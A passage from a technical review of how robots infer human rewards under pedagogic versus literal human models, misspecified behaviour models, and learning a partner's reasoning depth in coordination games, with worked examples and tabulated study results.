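Ho and colleagues also gave the coloured-tile demonstrations to three simulated observers: a literal one, a pragmatic one, and an uncertain one that considered both readings. All three formed more accurate beliefs after demonstrations from the showing group. The uncertain observer's belief in the correct reward function was 0.23 higher on average. Its belief that the demonstrator was teaching rose by only 0.09, so one demonstration often wouldn't reveal which group someone was in.

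Ho and colleagues report that human judgements followed the same general pattern as the beliefs of the simulated literal and pragmatic observers. So on their account a pragmatic reading helps a little, while on Milli and Dragan's it doesn't help at all.

Part of the explanation may be that the two papers measure different things. Milli and Dragan scored a robot only on whether its top choice among the eight reward functions was correct. Ho and colleagues measured how much probability their simulated observers gave to the right answer. Suppose all three colours are safe. Robot A gives this a probability of 0.40 and splits the rest equally between "only orange is dangerous" and "only purple is dangerous". Robot B gives the truth 0.45 and "only orange is dangerous" 0.55. Robot B gives the truth more probability and has a higher average belief in the correct status of each colour (0.82 compared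 with 0.80), but only robot A's top choice is correct. A pragmatic robot that often ranks the truth a close second, or is confident in a reward function that is wrong about only one colour, could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The models' parameters matter too. Milli and Dragan describe their pedagogic model as fitted to the human data, but they took its parameters from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them because they produced paths that looked comparable to the human ones, not because they gave the best statistical fit. The model also used the same values for every participant, although later fits to individuals varied a great deal.

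One of these settings, the temperature, makes it hard to separate reasoning depth from noise. Temperature is 1/β, so higher values mean more erratic choices. In the 2018 simulations, literal people were almost perfectly consistent, with a temperature of 0.08, but the literal observer assumed 3.0 and the pragmatic observer assumed 1.0 for a teacher. If two options differ by two points, a literal person at 0.08 would choose the worse one about once in 70 billion times, while the literal observer's temperature implies a 34% chance. The pragmatic observer's temperature implies a 12% chance that a teacher would choose the worse option, if the two-point difference includes the teaching bonus.

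An observer that expects more mistakes draws weaker conclusions from each step, so unusual behaviour misleads it less. If Milli and Dragan's literal robot used the same setting, some of its robustness may have come from expecting noise rather than literal behaviour. Milli and Dragan define only one temperature for literal people and don't give its value. This possibility is worth ruling out because, in Malik and colleagues' simulated cooking games, the robot's assumption about noise could matter as much as its assumption about depth.

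The results from human observers don't settle which robot is better, because the observers weren't following either robot's formula. People who read nothing about teaching may still have suspected it when they saw someone going in circles. Those who read the instruction could draw on their own experience of how people teach, which may include habits the model leaves out, such as swerving. Their small gain suggests that an observer who expects a lesson can recover some additional information from demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the pedagogic model does so.

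In both analyses, teaching improves the evidence itself. Ho and colleagues had already found this in 2016 with a standard inverse reinforcement learning method that did not account for teaching. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learned from the showing group than when it learned from the doing group. This supports the theorem's step that teaching helps a literal robot, at least for this task. The pragmatic robot's further advantage requires a better model of teachers than those used so far.

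None of these experiments tests what people do when a learner is watching but nobody has asked them to teach. The doing group had no audience to inform, while the showing group had explicit instructions to teach and a financial incentive to follow them. Someone tidying her kitchen while a household robot watches fits neither group, because she has a reason to teach the robot but may not think of doing so.

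### How deeply people reason in other tasks

Studies of other games suggest that people usually reason only a few levels deep. *Communication in Action* relies on a model by Camerer and colleagues (2004), in which each player assumes that the others reason less deeply than she does. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, reports that Camerer and colleagues found an average depth of 1.5 when they fitted this model to a large collection of games between people. The model assumes that depths follow a Poisson distribution, so with an average of 1.5, about 22% of players would be at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 19% higher.

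If teaching followed the same distribution, the literal robot would match 22% of people and the pragmatic robot 33%, and the largest group would reason more deeply than either robot assumes. These shares may not apply to teaching, because in many of the games economists study, a player gains by outguessing an opponent, while a teacher gains when the learner understands her. Economists also estimate a player's level from her behaviour in one kind of game, and she might reason more or less deeply in another.

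Communication games are a closer comparison. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games* (2023) cites earlier findings that people rarely use more than one or two levels of reasoning in them. In its own simulations, which start from how speakers of 110 languages name colours, a single round of reasoning already made communication more accurate. The survey of agent models reports that artificial agents playing repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiating similarly gained no significant benefit from reasoning beyond level 2.

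In a reference game, a speaker and a listener see the same objects, and the listener must work out which one the speaker's word refers to. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared people's answers in one such game with two models of pragmatic listeners at different depths. The models can make different predictions about the effect of further reasoning, but they fit the answers about equally well. So even in this simple setting, data that fit one account of deeper reasoning may also fit another.

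People also seem to take each other's reasoning depth into account. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg had participants interpret ambiguous messages from speakers presented as children or adults. Participants' beliefs about the speaker's reasoning ability affected how they read the messages. Mayn's dissertation, which uses the same kind of task, looks for the cognitive abilities that explain differences between listeners. A robot that always assumes the same depth ignores both how people adjust to their partner and how they differ from each other.

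## Whether a more accurate model of the human gives better inference

The pragmatic robot lost its advantage with real teachers, who didn't teach as its model predicted. Milli and Dragan had a more accurate model of these teachers, a mixture of literal and pedagogic steps, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately.

### What the mixture robot assumed

Milli and Dragan gave the mixture robot the showing group's real demonstrations and measured how often it identified the right reward function. They used one value of α, the share of pedagogic steps, for all participants.

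Their introduction describes a different test, in which the robot "estimated how pedagogic each person is". They estimated a separate α for each person, but they don't report a robot that used those values to interpret real demonstrations. The result therefore counts against a single average mixture, but it doesn't show whether a robot that adjusted to each person would do better.

That second test would also be harder to run. Milli and Dragan used the true reward function to fit each person's α. A working robot doesn't know that function, so it would have to infer α and the reward together, as a hedging robot does.

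Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's judgements. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, researchers often give each rater a separate β. This allows for people who choose less reliably than others, but not for people who choose in order to teach.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring rewards

Milli and Dragan explain the result by separating two measures of a human model. Suppose person i wants θᵢ and does xᵢ, and the model m gives a probability m(x | θ) to each behaviour. Then

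predictive likelihood = Π m(xᵢ | θᵢ)

inferential likelihood = Π m(θᵢ | xᵢ)

where m(θ | x) is the belief that a robot reaches by applying Bayes' rule with the model m and its prior p(θ). The first measure is high if people did what the model predicted, given what they wanted. The second is high if the robot can work out what they wanted from what they did.

Bayes' rule also connects the two:

predictive likelihood = inferential likelihood × Π m(xᵢ) / Π p(θᵢ)

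Here m(x) is the probability of behaviour x, averaged over the prior. The prior terms are the same for every model. A model can therefore raise its predictive likelihood just by better predicting which behaviours are common overall, which doesn't help a robot tell one reward from another.

For example, suppose a model underestimates how often people step back onto the previous tile, by the same factor under all eight reward functions. Correcting the error would improve the model's predictions but leave the robot with the same beliefs after such a step. This may partly explain why the mixture robot gained nothing, since much of the mixture's better fit could have come from a few surprising steps, though Milli and Dragan didn't check this.

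### A counterexample with nine people

Milli and Dragan also prove that the more predictive of two models can be worse for inference. Their example has two possible rewards, three possible behaviours and nine observations. The first two rows of the table show the observation counts, and the other rows show each model's probabilities.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, wants θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
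| Observed, wants θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, wants θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, wants θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, wants θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, wants θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 has a predictive likelihood of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, and model 2 has (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵. Model 1 is four times as good.

The robot starts inference with an even prior. Under both models, only people who want θ₁ choose x₁, and only people who want θ₂ choose x₃, so the robot is certain and right about six of the nine people. The models differ only on the three who chose x₂. Under model 1, x₂ is equally likely from either group, so the robot gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 for each of the three, and the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, x₂ is twice as likely from someone who wants θ₂, so the robot gives the right answer a probability of 1/3 for the one person who wants θ₁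 and 2/3 for each of the two who want θ₂. The inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than under model 1.

The paper prints this last value as (1/3)(2/3)³, which equals 0.099. That is less than 1/8 and would contradict the claim. It must be a misprint, because only three people chose x₂, so there can be only three factors. With the corrected value, the claim holds.

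Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, so no model could predict these people better. The problem is the robot's prior, which gives θ₂ a probability of one half even though six of the nine people want θ₂. Model 2 exaggerates how often such people choose x₂, which happens to shift the robot's belief in the same direction as a better prior would. If the robot starts with a probability of 2/3 for θ₂, model 1 scores 4/27 and model 2 scores 16/125, so model 1 is better on both measures.

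A robot with the right prior and a perfectly accurate human model can't improve its average log loss by switching to another model. A more accurate model can hurt only if the prior or another part of the human model is still wrong. In the experiment with coloured tiles, the prior was right because each participant gave one demonstration for each of the eight reward functions, so the counterexample's mechanism can't explain why the mixture robot failed to improve. The more likely cause is that the mixture, though better than its parts, was still a poor model of how people teach.

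### Fitting a model for inference

An alternative is to choose the human model with the highest inferential likelihood. In the counterexample, model 2 is the best possible choice by that standard, even though it implies that people who want θ₂ choose x₂ twice as often as x₃, when they actually choose x₃ twice as often as x₂. If the robot later met equal numbers of people who wanted θ₁ and θ₂, and they behaved as before, model 2 would do worse than model 1. A model fitted this way may compensate for a particular wrong prior and then fail when the population changes.

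Fitting a model of the human for inference also requires examples of behaviour from people whose rewards are known. Experimenters can assign the rewards, as Ho and colleagues did, but a household robot doesn't know what its owner wants. It can't easily learn both her rewards and how she acts on them from her behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both a reward function and a behavioural model from one set of data.

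Inference is also harder to score than prediction. Scoring a prediction requires only the probability of what the person did under her true reward, while scoring an inference also requires that probability under every other candidate reward. The program must recalculate all of these probabilities whenever it adjusts the model. With a pedagogic model, each recalculation means planning again for a teacher who tracks a literal observer's beliefs. This is manageable for eight reward functions, but for a continuous range of rewards, the sum over candidates becomes an integral.

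### How far a small error can mislead

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives nearly right rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that it may not, but that it does under a condition they consider reasonable. They measured a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real person, which is the average, over the person's actual behavior, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its probability under the model.

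Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible human within that limit whose demonstrations lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. They construct this human by taking the robot's model and adding a spike of probability around exactly the actions in the data, but only for one reward function, far from the one the robot will infer. The spike is narrow enough to keep the divergence tiny. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely in practice, since she would favour one precise action and almost never take the ones next to it.

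The positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, once an action starts to become less attractive as a parameter rises, raising the parameter further can't make it more attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the divergence, where c measures how strongly the function curves.

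Assuming the wrong depth produces a substantial error by this measure. When grass is allowed in the garden example, the literal model's divergence from a pedagogic owner is 0.37 nats, and the pedagogic model's divergence from a literal owner is 0.51. In Milli and Dragan's original version, where a pedagogic owner always uses the grass, the figures are 0.69 and infinity. Divergence is greatest when a model rules out things people really do, and a model of a determined teacher rules out many possible actions.

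The constant c can also be too small for the bound to be useful. In the paperclip game, suppose the human follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If she considers only her own two items, c is about 1.7. If she also counts the robot's 90 items, c is about 10⁻¹⁴. She then almost always makes two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.2, so the robot can't tell from her choice which it is, and the bound permits any error.

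Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In simulated grids, they made the human underestimate how often her moves would go astray, or care too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence. They then collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as its model of the player became less like a near-optimal player and more like these people.

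Milli and Dragan's apparently opposite result came from a different kind of test. Hong and colleagues trained one artificial player to imitate all 10 people and treated it as the true human, so their model ended up exactly right and individual differences disappeared. Milli and Dragan's mixture never got that close to real teachers. The theorem doesn't rule out their result either, because it only limits how large the error can be. Lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so Hong and colleagues' statement that better models "monotonically improve" the learned reward is too strong.

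Larger errors in the model can make inference much worse. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did. One simulated human saw only a few steps ahead and went for a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away. The robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one.

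Errors that persist also add up. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on a learner's losses, and these bounds depend on how far people's feedback departs in total from the assumed model. That total may stay small if people lapse only occasionally. But a robot that assumes the wrong reasoning depth misreads the same person in the same way each time, so the total would keep growing.

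### Which errors are harmless with unlimited data

Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong model of the human. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out what a robot would conclude if it knew a person's behaviour exactly. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality learns a reward function with the right optimal policies if and only if, in every situation, the actions she takes most often are exactly the ones that are best for her. Her behaviour can otherwise differ from the Boltzmann formula in any way. A robot that assumes she is perfectly rational can't tolerate any deviation from its model.

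Teachers can break this condition. A pedagogic owner who has no preference between grass and pavement still walks on the grass nine times in ten. A literal robot that considers every possible reward will conclude that she prefers grass, by about 2.2 points if it assumes β = 1, and more data will make it more certain. If it considers only "allowed" and "forbidden", it reaches the right answer as soon as she steps on the grass. Restricting the candidates helps here because nobody in the example prefers grass. The analysis also assumes that she acts the same way whenever she is in the same place, but a teacher may stop teaching once she thinks the robot has understood.

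In this analysis, a wrong value of β is a harmless error. It makes the robot misjudge the scale of the rewards but not how they rank policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the rescaled reward must be within the range the robot considers. A wrong assumption about noise did a lot of damage in the cooking simulations of Malik and colleagues, but those robots saw only a few actions and chose from a fixed list of recipes, so they couldn't correct for the error by rescaling.

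In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate replaced the test of right or wrong with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A Boltzmann robot's inferred reward function stays within a given distance of the true one only if the person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts for some reward function within that distance. The pedagogic owner behaves as a literal owner who enjoys her lawn would, and enjoying the lawn is more than slightly different from having no preference about it.

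They then show that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is safe against small departures from it. At β = 1, someone who prefers grass by 0.02 points walks on it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers pavement by 0.02 points walks on grass 49.5% of the time. A change of one percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other, though the distance between their preferences is 1. The result may be less alarming in practice than it seems, because the distance ignores how much people care, and choosing the wrong path for either person would lose them 0.02 points. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can have nearly equal parameters and rank all policies in opposite orders.

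The two groups also reach different conclusions about people who discount the future at a slightly different rate from the one the robot assumes. Hong and colleagues show that the error is at most proportional to the difference. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5 on their scale. The results differ mainly because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones constructed to look alike at one rate and very different at another, while the robot in Hong and colleagues' grids had to infer only a single number. Skalse and Abate agree that a shorter list of candidates may avoid the problem, provided it includes the true reward. However, the pragmatic robot still lost its lead in the experiment with coloured tiles, which had only eight candidates, all known to the robot.

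### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about what else a person could have done. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never notices the cheaper ones. The robot assumes she considered both and infers that she likes flashy packaging.

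One study simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with lava, and measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of alternative routes. When the best route was open to the person and the robot knew about it, the loss was close to zero on average. Assuming too many alternatives helped slightly. The study also includes a proof that the average loss is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either of two sets, and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one.

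A false belief can help because one error could offset another, as in the counterexample with nine people. The robot's model was wrong even when it had the right alternatives, because it expected some noise, while the simulated people always chose their best available route.

Losses were worst when the person couldn't take the best route and had options the robot didn't know about. The average loss was then 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7, compared with a largest loss of 1.6 in the nearest milder case. In one example, the person chose the better of two long routes through lava. The robot knew only of shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that she wanted a long route with a lot of lava.

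A pragmatic robot that misreads a literal owner also wrongly assumes she considered another option, in this case a clearer message. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of alternatives to be safe, but that advice doesn't carry over to messages because it would invite this mistake. A robot that assumes the wrong depth can also infer the opposite of the truth, as when the literal robot in the earlier example opens the window for someone whose silence means "closed".

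### Assuming less about the human

Some recent work has made human models deeper. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) considers several agents, such as drivers in traffic, who may be wrong about each other's goals. The usual method assumes that each agent knows the others' goals. The paper's method also infers what each agent thinks the others want. In a simulated driving scenario, it detected false beliefs that the usual method missed, and the usual method made significant prediction errors. This is the closest recent parallel to a robot that interprets at too shallow a level, but "level" here refers to beliefs about goals, not rounds of reasoning. Better predictions also don't guarantee better inference, as the nine-person example shows.

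Weaker assumptions are safer but may leave the robot with too little information to infer a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what a robot can infer from someone who is still learning the task. Knowing that her average performance approaches the best possible generally isn't enough to recover her full preferences, because she may reveal nothing about how she ranks the options she rejects. The improving response assumed in Milli and Dragan's theorem is similarly weak. It is enough to rank the four pairings, but a pragmatic robot needs a much more specific model of the human to interpret her behavior.

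A robot might instead assume only that the person gives up little of her own reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a method like this. It takes a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, and rules out every reward function under which her shortfall would exceed that limit. The robot doesn't need to know whether she is teaching. In the experiment with coloured tiles, the showing group earned about as many points as the doing group, so a modest limit should cover most people in both.

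In the garden, this robot would learn from a walk on the grass that grass is allowed, but it would learn nothing from a walk on the pavement. If it kept its belief at one half after a pavement walk, its expected log loss would be 0.520 with a literal owner and 0.381 with a pedagogic one. The pragmatic robot does worse with a literal owner, at 0.647, but the literal robot does better than this robot with both owners, at 0.477 with the literal one and 0.258 with the pedagogic one.

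## Whether a partner's depth can be learned during interaction

A robot that works with a person over many rounds can estimate her reasoning depth as they interact, instead of assuming it in advance. It can predict what she would do next at each depth, watch what she does, and favour the depth that predicts best. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests this method in artificial agents. The method worked well with partners whose depth stayed fixed, but one version failed completely in some tasks when two copies of it played together.

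### Depth in a coordination game

The agents ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. An agent at depth 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An agent at depth 1 predicts what a depth 0 partner would do and picks the action that best fits that prediction, and an agent at depth 2 does the same for a depth 1 partner. Both agents have the same reward and know what it is, so neither has anything to teach the other. They only have to coordinate their actions without talking.

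In the simplest task, a matrix game, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the most each can earn over 15 rounds is 75. Every game starts as if both had just made the same choice. If the agents remember only the last round, a depth 0 agent responds to this failure by switching. A depth 1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A depth 2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. The pair succeeds when one switches and the other stays, and both then repeat their choices until the end.

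Mu and colleagues call two agents "aligned" if their depths are one apart. Earlier sections matched a level 1 robot with a level 1 human, but that differs mostly in how the levels are counted. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a single sequence of literal human (H0), literal robot (R1), pedagogic human (H2) and pragmatic robot (R3). In this sequence, every human-robot pair is one level apart except the literal human and the pragmatic robot, the pairing that Milli and Dragan's theorem ranks last. In every aligned pair, at least one partner is right about the other. This is enough in a coordination game, but a literal robot can still learn less from a teacher than a pragmatic robot would.

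The other tasks took place in two grids, where the agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other, and a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where they made and delivered onion soup. In the narrow grid, one agent had to step away from its goal to let the other pass. Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times and counted a failed run as taking the maximum time, 30 steps in the grids and 100 in the kitchen. Where the agents' depths differ, the table shows the average over both role assignments.

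| Depths | Matrix game, remembering one round (points) | Matrix game, remembering totals (points) | Wide grid (steps) | Narrow grid (steps) | Cooking (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

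These differences are very large, partly because two agents score poorly on these tasks when they think alike. Mu and colleagues started each matrix game from a failure and made the kitchen fully symmetric. Two agents that flipped a coin in every round of the matrix game would average 37.5 points, but the misaligned pairs scored 0 because both agents drew the same conclusion from the same situation, with almost no randomness to make their choices differ.

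Success in the matrix game doesn't prove that either agent understands the other. For example, a depth 3 agent would stay after a failure, so it would coordinate perfectly with a depth 0 agent that it had mistaken for depth 2.

### When the choice of depth matters less

Mu and colleagues tried a matrix game with three options, where the agents again scored by choosing differently, so two of the three options succeed whatever the partner chooses. They also raised the language model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its choices more random.

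With one round of memory, misaligned pairs averaged between 40.5 and 66.0 points, and aligned pairs between 46.5 and 74.0. The lowest aligned score came from a depth 1 agent with a depth 2 partner. It was below the 50 points that random play would have earned, and four of the five misaligned pairings beat it. The score was probably low because a depth 1 agent has two equally good replies to the choice it expects, so a depth 2 partner can only guess which one the agent will pick.

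Because the number of options and the temperature changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But teaching probably resembles this game more than the one with two options. A person can often convey the same lesson in several ways, and her choices are erratic, so a robot that knows her depth may still not predict exactly what she will do.

### Learning the depth from errors

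The adaptive agent keeps three models of its partner, one for each depth. Researchers in online learning call such models "experts". Each round has four steps:

1. Each expert predicts the partner's next action.
2. The agent uses the experts' past errors to choose one prediction.
3. It picks the action that fits best with that prediction.
4. It sees what the partner did and adds one error to the record of every expert that was wrong.

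Mu and colleagues tested two rules for step 2. Follow-the-leader chooses the expert with the fewest errors. Hedge chooses at random, with probabilities

P(k) = exp(−η · errors of expert k) / Σ exp(−η · errors of expert j)

where the sum runs over all the experts. With their setting of η = 1, each error multiplies an expert's weight by about 0.37. When the partner has two options, this is the same as applying Bayes' rule with even starting odds and assuming that the partner does what the right expert predicts 73% of the time. Hedge therefore learns much as the hedging robot does, but it acts differently. The hedging robot acts on its combined beliefs, while Hedge picks one depth at random and acts as if it were certain.

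Both rules have guarantees about their errors. With N experts, T rounds and a suitable η, Hedge is expected to make at most on the order of √(T log N) more errors than the best single expert, so the extra errors per round shrink towards zero as T grows. The guarantee covers only predictions, and the expert that predicts best may still have the wrong depth.

In the next table, the first figure in each cell is for follow-the-leader and the second is for Hedge. The matrix game is the version with two options and one round of memory.

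| Partner | Matrix game (points) | Narrow grid (steps) | Cooking (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at depth 0 | 75.0 / 73.1 | 7.3 / 8.7 | 44.4 / 47.0 |
| Fixed at depth 1 | 70.0 / 70.0 | 9.9 / 10.0 | 52.0 / 55.4 |
| Fixed at depth 2 | 75.0 / 72.9 | 7.9 / 8.8 | 46.5 / 46.9 |
| Another adaptive agent of the same kind | 0.0 / 68.2 | 27.2 / 8.6 | 51.2 / 50.5 |

With fixed partners, the adaptive agents did nearly as well as agents that had the right depth from the start. Follow-the-leader's scores in the matrix game are consistent with it breaking ties in favour of depth 0. It would then start with the right prediction for partners at depths 0 and 2, who both switch. With a depth 1 partner, it would lose one round, worth 5 points, and then correct its prediction.

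The adaptive agent learned its partner's depth quickly because the experts made definite and opposite predictions. In the kitchen, it learned nothing from the first four steps, when the two agents didn't need to coordinate their actions. At step 5, both agents headed for the same spot near the pot. A depth 0 partner tried to move there anyway, while a depth 1 partner waited, and the weights began to change.

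In the matrix game, a simpler agent that flips a coin after every failure and repeats its choice after every success would do almost as well as one that estimates its partner's depth. It would lose one round on average with a partner at any of the three depths, or with a copy of itself, and so earn about 70 points. The matrix game is therefore weak evidence that estimating depth is worthwhile.

Mu and colleagues ran a harder test in the kitchen, pairing different kinds of agent, including a simple planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the follow-the-leader agent finished in 48.1 steps and the Hedge agent in 49.2, compared with 56.0 to 64.6 for agents with a fixed depth. But the trained agent took 49.1 steps without estimating anyone's depth. The adaptive agents' advantage over it was more consistent times.

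The adaptive agents usually classified both the planner and the trained agent as depth 0. Mu and colleagues conclude that neither shows genuine theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. The weights don't quite establish this, since they show only that the depth-0 model predicted best of the three. An agent also can't recognise reasoning deeper than the models it holds. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) includes this limit in its formal account, in which an agent can't simulate reasoning beyond its own capacity even if it believes its partner is more sophisticated.

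A correct estimate of a partner's depth helps only if the agent can act on it. In *EnactToM* (2026), Juneja, Lu and colleagues found that seven leading language models could often say what a partner knew, yet none completed any of the hard household tasks in all three attempts. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) proposes to measure this gap by comparing the depth of a model's written reasoning with the depth its action implies. Mu and colleagues' agents explicitly link prediction to choice, because the program gives the language model the predicted action before asking it to choose.

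### When both agents adapt

Two follow-the-leader agents earned nothing when paired in the matrix game. Both first assume that the other is at depth 0 and will switch, so both stay. Each now has evidence that the other is at depth 1 and will stay again, so both switch. That leaves the experts tied, and the cycle repeats. Each agent's prediction is wrong in every round, although each of its experts would have been right about half the time.

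Two Hedge agents eventually stop switching at the same time because each chooses at random. When they draw different predictions, one switches while the other stays, and both then keep their choices. Two follow-the-leader agents also did badly in the grids but did well in the kitchen, perhaps because choices there were less predictable and gave them more chances to stop switching together.

The failure occurs because two identical agents move at the same time. A person and a household robot aren't identical, and in the simplest assistance game the robot sees what the person does before it responds, so they are unlikely to get stuck in this way. However, a person who adjusts to the robot may not stay at one depth long enough for the robot to learn it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) predicts that language models will keep one level throughout a repeated game,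 while people will change theirs.

Both rules from Mu and colleagues would respond slowly to such a change because they count old errors as heavily as new ones. Suppose a partner acts at depth 0 for 20 rounds and then at depth 1, and the two experts disagree every time. Follow-the-leader won't prefer depth 1 until the 21st round after the change. If the agent multiplies its old error counts by 0.9 before adding each new result, it switches to depth 1 after six rounds. But this also discounts useful evidence about a partner who hasn't changed.

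Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) use a forgetting factor of this kind in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*. Their robot shares control of a moving system with a simulated human and has models of the human at five levels. Every 0.06 seconds, it compares the system's actual movement with each model's prediction and gives more probability to the models that came closer. It doesn't need to measure the human's input directly. In one test, a simulated human mixed the levels but acted mostly at level 3, and the robot's estimate of the mixture was almost exact after 8 seconds. The estimates were less accurate for two other simulated humans.

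Ascencio Trejo and colleagues also compared three ways to use the estimate. A robot that responded to the whole distribution of levels had a total cost of 112, compared with 188 for one that responded to the most likely level and 155 for one that averaged its stored responses to all the levels. This favours keeping the uncertainty, as the hedging robot does. But the best robot also recalculated its action at each step while the other two relied on stored responses, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison used one starting position, and the robot knew the goal. Forgetting was turned off in these tests (the forgetting factor was set to 1), so they don't show how well the robot would follow a person whose level changed.

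### Learning drivers' rewards and levels together

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, addressed the harder problem of inferring both what people want and how deeply they reason. They used recordings of driving in which one car has to merge into another's lane. In their model, a level 0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects. A driver at any higher level assumes the others are one level below her and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Her reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety, with unknown weights ω.

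The program starts with a guess at the weights and works out how a driver at each level would behave with them. It then goes through each recording and updates its belief about the driver's level k:

P(k | actions up to t) ∝ P(action at t | k, ω) · P(k | actions up to t − 1)

Next, it adjusts ω to make the recorded actions more probable, counting each level in proportion to its current probability. It repeats the process until the weights settle.

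The program recovered weights that correlated strongly with the true weights of simulated players, in both the merging task and a version of Pac-Man. These players followed the program's own model of reasoning, so Tian and colleagues describe the comparison with other methods on simulated players as a sanity check. The main test used 30 recorded interactions for learning and 15 others for evaluation.

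| Method | Correct decisions about who yields | Average distance from the real paths |
|---|---|---|
| Infers each driver's level | 93% | 10.86 |
| Assumes that everyone reasons at depth 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| Assigns one leader and one follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The percentages match 14, 11 and 9 correct answers out of 15, so the lead over the depth 1 method may be only three interactions. In one example, the depth 1 method produced a deadlock in which both drivers tried to yield, much as two depth 1 agents wait for each other in the matrix game.

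The assumption about depth also changed what the program inferred about the drivers' priorities. The depth 1 method inferred that both drivers cared mainly about safety and comfort. When the program inferred the levels too, it concluded that the merging driver balanced safety, comfort and progress, while the driver with the right of way cared more about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues consider this more plausible, because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. Nobody knows how much the real drivers valued each aim, though, and a model that predicts behaviour better doesn't always infer rewards better.

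The program could separate reward from level because it assumed that drivers in the same position had the same weights in all 30 recordings, while their levels could differ from one recording to the next. A household robot has one owner whose wishes vary from task to task, so it would have to assume instead that her depth stays the same while the rewards change. Even a constant depth is a strong assumption. Tian and colleagues assumed it within each recording, but noticed that drivers seemed to compete for an advantage at the start of an interaction.

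### What carries over to teaching

In the games of Mu and colleagues, the agents know the reward, so a wrong prediction is evidence only against the assumed depth. When a robot doesn't know what a person wants, a wrong prediction may mean that either the assumed reward or the assumed depth is wrong. The robot therefore needs an expert for every combination of reward and depth. The experiment with coloured tiles had eight reward functions, so a robot considering both literal and pedagogic behaviour would need 16 experts.

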